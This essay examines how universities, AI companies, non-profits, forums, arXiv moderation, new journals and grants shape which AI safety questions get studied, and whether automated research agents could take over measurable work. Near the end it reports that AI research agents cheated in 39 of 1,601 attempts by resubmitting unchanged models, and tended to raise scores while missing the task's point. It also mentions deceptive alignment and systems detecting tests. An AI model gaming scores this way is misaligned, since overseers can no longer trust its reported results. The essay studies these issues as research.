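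In October, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He acknowledged that employees there had far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he was not judging those who stayed. But he thought their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He was also hiring for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

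Bengio's argument is mostly about what the companies are building, not which questions their safety staff choose. How much leaving would improve a researcher's choice of questions depends on what she needs for her work. A researcher who tests unreleased models loses access to them when she resigns. One who studies how a future system could escape human control loses much less, and she probably has more to gain, because her work has little value for current products and might embarrass her employer.

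### Speed, donors and approval outside both

Benton's next job was at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Such organizations can take up a question soon after a new model makes it relevant. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, described people who expect human-level AI within two years as feeling that there is no time to stand around writing. They avoid the delays of conference review, but results that aren't written up properly are hard for others to check.

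Few funders support this work, partly because US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. A student whose topic is rejected by the main safety funders may have nowhere else to apply, particularly if those funders take advice from the same people, whereas a student rejected by one university can try hundreds of others. METR has hired people from the leading AI companies and from organizations tied to effective altruism, including funders. These hires know the subject well, but they may share the assumptions of those who fund it.

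Approval on the forums also comes from insiders. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must earn significant trust from existing members, for example by posting excellent alignment research on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. Members think this requirement keeps discussion at a high level, but it means people already in the field decide which newcomers' ideas deserve attention.

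A commenter in another forum discussion thought that fast growth had made status more valuable on the forums, which lacked machine learning's standards of rigor. In the commenter's view, this rewards people for announcing new research directions, inventing catchy terms, using mathematics that impresses readers without establishing anything useful, and pleasing prominent researchers. The commenter had heard that personality and celebrity play a similar role in the weaker social sciences. A forum author who tests someone else's idea and finds a small flaw may get less attention than one who gives a new idea a memorable name.

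The commenter also gave a reason to doubt this, saying that most people in the community think they are working on the most important problem in history and would not publish something to advance their careers if it drew attention away from better research. But a sincere author can easily believe that her own direction is better.

Conference papers also introduce new terminology, such as "goal misgeneralization," which comes from the title of an ICML paper. The same commenter cited an older critique of machine learning papers and expected the forums to repeat many of the faults it described.

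The forums are best at correcting mistakes quickly. A reader can point out an error on the day a post appears, and the author can fix it that evening, while NeurIPS authors wait more than two months for their first reviews. But the people most likely to notice certain errors, such as neuroscientists or specialists in language processing, may never see the post.

### Moving forum work to arXiv

Researchers can reach those readers without waiting for a conference by posting a preprint on arXiv. But arXiv's moderators decide which papers to accept, and the rules have become stricter in the past fourteen months.

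In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that computer science review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before being submitted to arXiv. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their own discretion, according to HKUST Library. arXiv attributed the change to a flood of submissions, made worse by language models that can quickly write papers without new research results.

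arXiv's rule is narrower than many people first thought. 404 Media corrected an article that implied arXiv would refuse every computer science paper still under review. A safety researcher with an experiment or a theorem can post it as before. The rule makes posting harder for conceptual research, because an essay on how a future AI system could get past its safeguards may contain a new and important argument, but a moderator could reasonably classify it as a position paper.

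The rule reverses the usual order of publication for papers in this category. Researchers can post a preprint of an experimental paper before a conference decides on it, but they can't post a position paper until it has been accepted. After a single rejection, acceptance could easily take most of a year, while the experimental paper gathers citations.

The new practice began several years after Kirchner and colleagues collected their data, so it cannot explain why theorists were mostly absent from arXiv then. But anyone who counts preprints from 2026 will find fewer conceptual papers than people wrote, and could mistake a change in moderation for a change in what researchers work on.

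A second obstacle for newcomers is that first-time arXiv authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Until January 2026, they could submit with an email address from a reputable research institution. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to growing numbers of fraudulent submissions. A MATS fellow can probably ask her mentor for an endorsement, but a philosopher who has been writing alone on LessWrong may not know anyone who qualifies to give one.

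AI tools could make it much easier to turn a forum post into a paper, for example by adding the expected literature review, but the author needs to check every reference in it. TNW reports that arXiv will ban researchers for a year if they submit AI-written papers they have not read.

The Stanford Digital Repository, an alternative to arXiv for preprints, invites Stanford authors to deposit review and position papers and immediately get a permanent identifier, which makes the papers easy to cite. But it is little help to independent researchers, and machine learning researchers are more likely to look on arXiv.

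### Comparing the settings

Outsiders can correct a company's mistakes only if it gives them enough access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety evaluators the same access as employees. But Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive.

Employees who talk to evaluators may also be taking a risk. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers this fall for allegedly mishandling confidential information. The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, one of them was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns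 or speaking out. Even if that is true, other employees may become more cautious about what they tell outsiders.

| Setting | What it rewards | What it neglects | Who can correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and conferences | Regular papers that reviewers can judge quickly | Arguments without a test; slow or uncertain projects | Anonymous reviewers and later teams, though few specialize in catastrophic risk |
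| AI companies | Research that improves products, protects reputations or satisfies regulators | Embarrassing findings; problems that do not affect current products | Colleagues, and outsiders as far as the company allows |
| Non-profits | Quick results on risks that donors care about | Topics that the main funders doubt | Funders' advisers, and anyone else if the work is written up |
| Safety forums | Original ideas that insiders admire | Careful tests of old ideas; earlier academic work on the same question | Any reader within days, though most share the author's background |

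No setting is best for every research question. A university is a good place for an experiment on an openly available model, because the student gets credit for it and people outside the project check it. Doing the same experiment at a non-profit might get the result out sooner but would not otherwise improve it much.

A researcher with a new argument about how humans could lose control of AI is more likely to find support at a non-profit and readers on the forums. But the people there are also the most likely to agree with the argument already, and arXiv's new practice makes it harder to reach anyone else.

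Academics could build careers on evidence that a company's safeguards do not work, because reviewers like papers that show how a widely used safeguard fails. But academics often lack the access they need to find this evidence. The company's employees have that access but may not be allowed to publish.

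## Proposals to change what is rewarded

Most proposals to change these incentives target one decision, such as what authors must write in a paper, which papers a venue accepts or how long a grant lasts. Few directly change whom universities and AI companies hire, so a young researcher has to judge whether a new reward will help her get a job.

### Risk statements on papers

The main conferences don't require authors to explain how their work could help prevent a catastrophe. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) designed a 15-question form for authors to fill in and attach to their papers. Authors explain how they expect the work to reduce existential risk and describe a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. They also explain why it improves safety more than general capabilities, and name a way it could make matters worse.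 Eight of the questions are checkboxes, including one for whether the approach depends strongly on human reliability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for several existing papers. One introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. On the form, they concede that the games offer few opportunities to seek power, and that the researchers had made a widely used software library more efficient, which helps general AI research a little. For another paper, on detecting backdoors, they admit that the work could be irrelevant if the backdoors people plant today are very different from hidden behavior in advanced AI.

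A critic on a safety forum expected most authors to treat the form as a formality. It reminded the critic of the safety questionnaires they had filled in as a psychology student, when people did the study they wanted and adjusted the answers just before the deadline. The critic thought authors could invent a scenario in which almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, and gave a paper on forecasting as an example. The critic had spent about two years on a forecasting platform before concluding that it didn't matter much for alignment. They also worried that researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helps.

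Thomas Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit the form, but thought they already exploited vagueness and personal influence more. An author who tells funders in conversation that a paper helps with safety can change the explanation for each listener, whereas a written answer is the same for everyone and critics can attack specific claims in it. Woodside would have been a bit worried about using the form at every conference, but was much more comfortable requiring it only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding.

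Even then, the form changes incentives only if someone checks the answers, because researchers will write persuasive scenarios if funders reward them. The answers about capabilities are harder to fake. Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to measure how much a method improves ordinary test scores as well as safety, and another team can repeat the measurement.

Researchers who write conceptual papers have nothing comparable to measure. One of the boxes is also for findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or have not been demonstrated on leading-edge models, and anyone writing about future systems would probably have to tick it. The form would therefore do more to direct experimenters toward catastrophic risk than to help conceptual research.

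### Conferences, prizes and a new journal

A researcher with an argument but no experiment can already submit to a workshop or to the position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers can also go to SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, or IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, but both cover much more than catastrophic risk.

Prizes can reward an argument without requiring a conference paper. Woodside helped judge a competition for arguments about AI risk, and the judges ignored submitters' names and entries' upvote counts. But they didn't think they had enough data to rank the best 80 or so entries accurately. A prize also comes after the work is done, so competing for one is financially risky for anyone who needs income in the meantime.

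The organizers of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment, thought that conceptual and mathematical work on alignment still had no good venue in academic publishing. About 120 people attended the first meeting, in Berkeley in 2024, and ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 in August 2026. Publishing nine workshop papers from the first meeting took the organizers more than eight months (ILIAD, 2025). They had assigned each author two papers to review at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. But the proceedings are non-archival, so a paper there probably does little for a job application.

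The Alignment Journal, a sister project, is archival. This year its editors began inviting papers from selected authors, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. In *An Alignment Journal*, managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel said they wanted work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. The eight senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who modeled the off-switch problem as a game.

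The journal's criteria nearly reverse the usual preference for legible work. A paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim can be a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors intend to reject benchmark papers without review, along with most evaluations that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance. For example, they would probably reject a paper on a new detector for malicious prompts but might well review an analysis of what it means to lose control of AI.

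The Alignment Journal also plans to pay for careful reading, which conceptual papers need more than most. One payment scale it has proposed starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the reviewer finishes ahead of a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early, would earn $1,200. One reviewer of each accepted paper would get another $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. A hiring committee that can't judge a paper on decision theory could learn much more from this guide than from knowing that the paper was accepted.

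Editors could game these rules by paying their friends more, and reviewers might suspect that a favorable report earns more than a critical one. Authors can withdraw a paper if they can't agree on the reviewer abstract, which gives the abstract's writer a reason to soften the criticism. The managing editors expect to adjust the payments as problems appear, or to drop them.

The new journal also has to earn a reputation, which limits the risks it can take. It covers moral philosophy, but when a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, an organizer answered that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt the journal early on. Researchers may respond by adding mathematics to arguments that don't need it, much as people in AI for social impact added theorems to please conference reviewers.

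The journal is archival, so publishing a paper there generally means giving up a conference publication, although the editors will consider substantially extended versions of conference papers. That is a large loss for someone who could get into NeurIPS, but a very small one for a philosopher whose paper no main conference would accept. Acceptance by the journal might also get the philosopher's paper onto arXiv, which takes position papers in computer science only after peer review.

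### Whether a separate venue isolates the field

In a discussion on a safety forum some years ago about founding an AI safety journal, one participant opposed the idea because it could isolate safety research from the rest of machine learning. Much of that research was already appearing at the best conferences, where other machine learning researchers could find it. The participant also thought that journals mattered a hundred times less than conferences in machine learning, that prestige takes a long time to build, and that the hope of better peer review was illusory.

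The Alignment Journal's narrow scope limits this danger. Its editors send most experimental safety papers back to the conferences, which publish little of the work the journal wants. If every paper on agent foundations or on strategy and forecasting had gone to a separate journal, the main conferences would have lost only 1.5% of their safety papers.

Those few papers may still matter disproportionately, because they are one way an ordinary machine learning researcher could come across the subject. The editors hope to compensate by recruiting reviewers from neighboring disciplines, including economists and physicists who would never review for NeurIPS. Researchers can also present a paper at a non-archival meeting such as ILIAD and still submit it to a main conference.

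The source of a venue's money also affects its independence. A pooled fund with many donors paid for the journal's first year. When a reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support, hoping to make their own kind of research more prestigious, an organizer said the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit.

### Longer and freer grants

A researcher who needs three years to answer a question needs funding before she has anything to submit. In the 2024 discussion of Adam Gleave's essay on doctorates, an experienced safety researcher complained that people who learned to lead research would find few good jobs afterward. The researcher said that large funders mostly invited proposals in narrow areas, and that the Long-Term Future Fund could take more than three months to decide and then paid for only a year at a time. The researcher was tempted to leave AI safety for a while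 and suspected that others would too. If they do, the field will lose people who wanted to choose their own questions.

The researcher proposed that funders offer grants lasting several years and invite applications from people they find promising, even if they don't find those people's current research exciting. The researcher also proposed founding an organization like a university department, which would hire research leads to pursue their own interests and help them raise money for their teams.

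The case for longer grants depends on how much a funder can learn from a year of work. Suppose a hard question takes three years to answer, half of such projects would eventually succeed, and a funder can pay for 300 years of research. With three-year grants, it supports 100 projects and 50 succeed. With one-year grants and a 70% chance of renewal each time, it starts about 137 projects, because many end early, and 67 reach the third year. About 34 of those succeed if renewal decisions are no better than chance, and all 67 succeed if reviewers can recognize every project that would fail.

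Short grants may work well for experiments, where a year of results usually shows whether an idea is promising. They are more likely to fail for conceptual research, because a researcher can spend a year usefully confused and appear to have wasted it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long appointments seem to have helped biologists in a similar position. But someone could exploit a long grant by doing very little, so a funder has to trust the people it chooses.

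Choosing which newcomers to fund is difficult. According to one reply to the researcher, they have few publications, and there is no easy test for research talent in general. Experts judge ideas best in their own area, so they tend to pick people who share their agenda. Open Philanthropy had tried to fund promising individuals more broadly through the Century Fellowship, but had discontinued it. Under the reply's proposal, a funder would appoint several "department chairs" with different agendas, and each would choose research leads. This would spread the money over more topics, but a newcomer would still have to impress one of the chairs.

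Gleave sympathized with the idea of an organization without a set agenda but said that FAR.AI, his non-profit, had to concentrate on research that excited its staff. He added that grantmakers have little time, so people with unfamiliar ideas need a quick way to show that the ideas are worth a closer look. A published paper is the obvious way to do this, and Krueger's proposal to fund only legible work would require one.

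Governments have also begun to pay researchers to take up alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and has since raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. Those grants average at most £450,000. That could let a professor hire someone to start on a new topic, but Myers estimated that biomedical scientists would want far more before substantially changing their own work.

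It may take less to reach people earlier in their careers. This fall Iliad ran a three-month fellowship in London in applied mathematics for alignment, with a mentor and $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Such a fellowship lets a mathematician find out whether her skills are useful for alignment without giving up a laboratory or a reputation. If nobody funds her work after the fellowship ends, she may then face the problem that the experienced researcher described.

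### Handing measurable work to AI

If AI systems can do the experiments that conference reviewers like, people could in principle spend more time on questions that are hard to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argued in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that working on well-specified problems takes people's time away from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgment more.

Their test case was training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training,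 the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and saw how it scored on three to five safety benchmarks. Each method was measured by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed on each benchmark, so raising a model's score from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

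Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

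The agents also had some of the habits that critics dislike in human researchers. 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique from the published literature. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

### What people would do instead

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Whether this leaves anyone free for conceptual research depends partly on how much credit employers give the resulting papers. If AI cuts the time needed for a benchmark paper from six months to two weeks, a student can write 26 a year instead of two. If hiring committees still give each paper the same credit, she gives up 26 papers when she spends a year on a hard conceptual question. A year of measurable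 work would earn her less than it used to only if committees cut the credit for each paper to less than a thirteenth of what it was.

Hiring committees may eventually give less weight to results that AI agents can produce. The agents cost about $4 an hour each to run, not counting the hardware for training, so five can work for 48 hours for less than $1,000. A result anyone can buy at that price is weak evidence that a candidate is a good researcher. But committees often take years to change their standards, and a student on the job market next year has to go by the current ones.

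If *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is right, AI companies and governments will need people for the hard-to-measure questions in any case. The paper argues that alignment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge badly. One is deciding what a test on today's models shows about a more capable one. Another is combining evidence from many studies, which may share the same flaws. For example, if three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If all three share the same flaw, the chance could be as high as 10%. Mistaking shared errors for independent ones is easier when agents produce hundreds of studies with similar methods, and training those agents to win human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely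 to notice.

Automation may also use up some of the time it is supposed to save. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organization Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. The agents also tended to raise the score while missing the point of the task. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using agents to run experiments that improve people's methods for checking other research. If that works, progress on measurable questions would make the less measurable ones easier to judge.

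For now, automation probably strengthens the incentive to do measurable work, because it makes that work easier while hiring committees still count papers. It also makes good benchmarks more valuable. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. NeurIPS already has a track for benchmarks, so an ambitious student could advance their career by building benchmarks for agents to optimize.

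However, some of the most serious failures have no benchmark, and agents cannot work on them until someone designs one. Designing one for deceptive alignment first requires working out what a test can establish about a system that can detect it is being tested. This is slow work, and a MATS fellow has little time for it.
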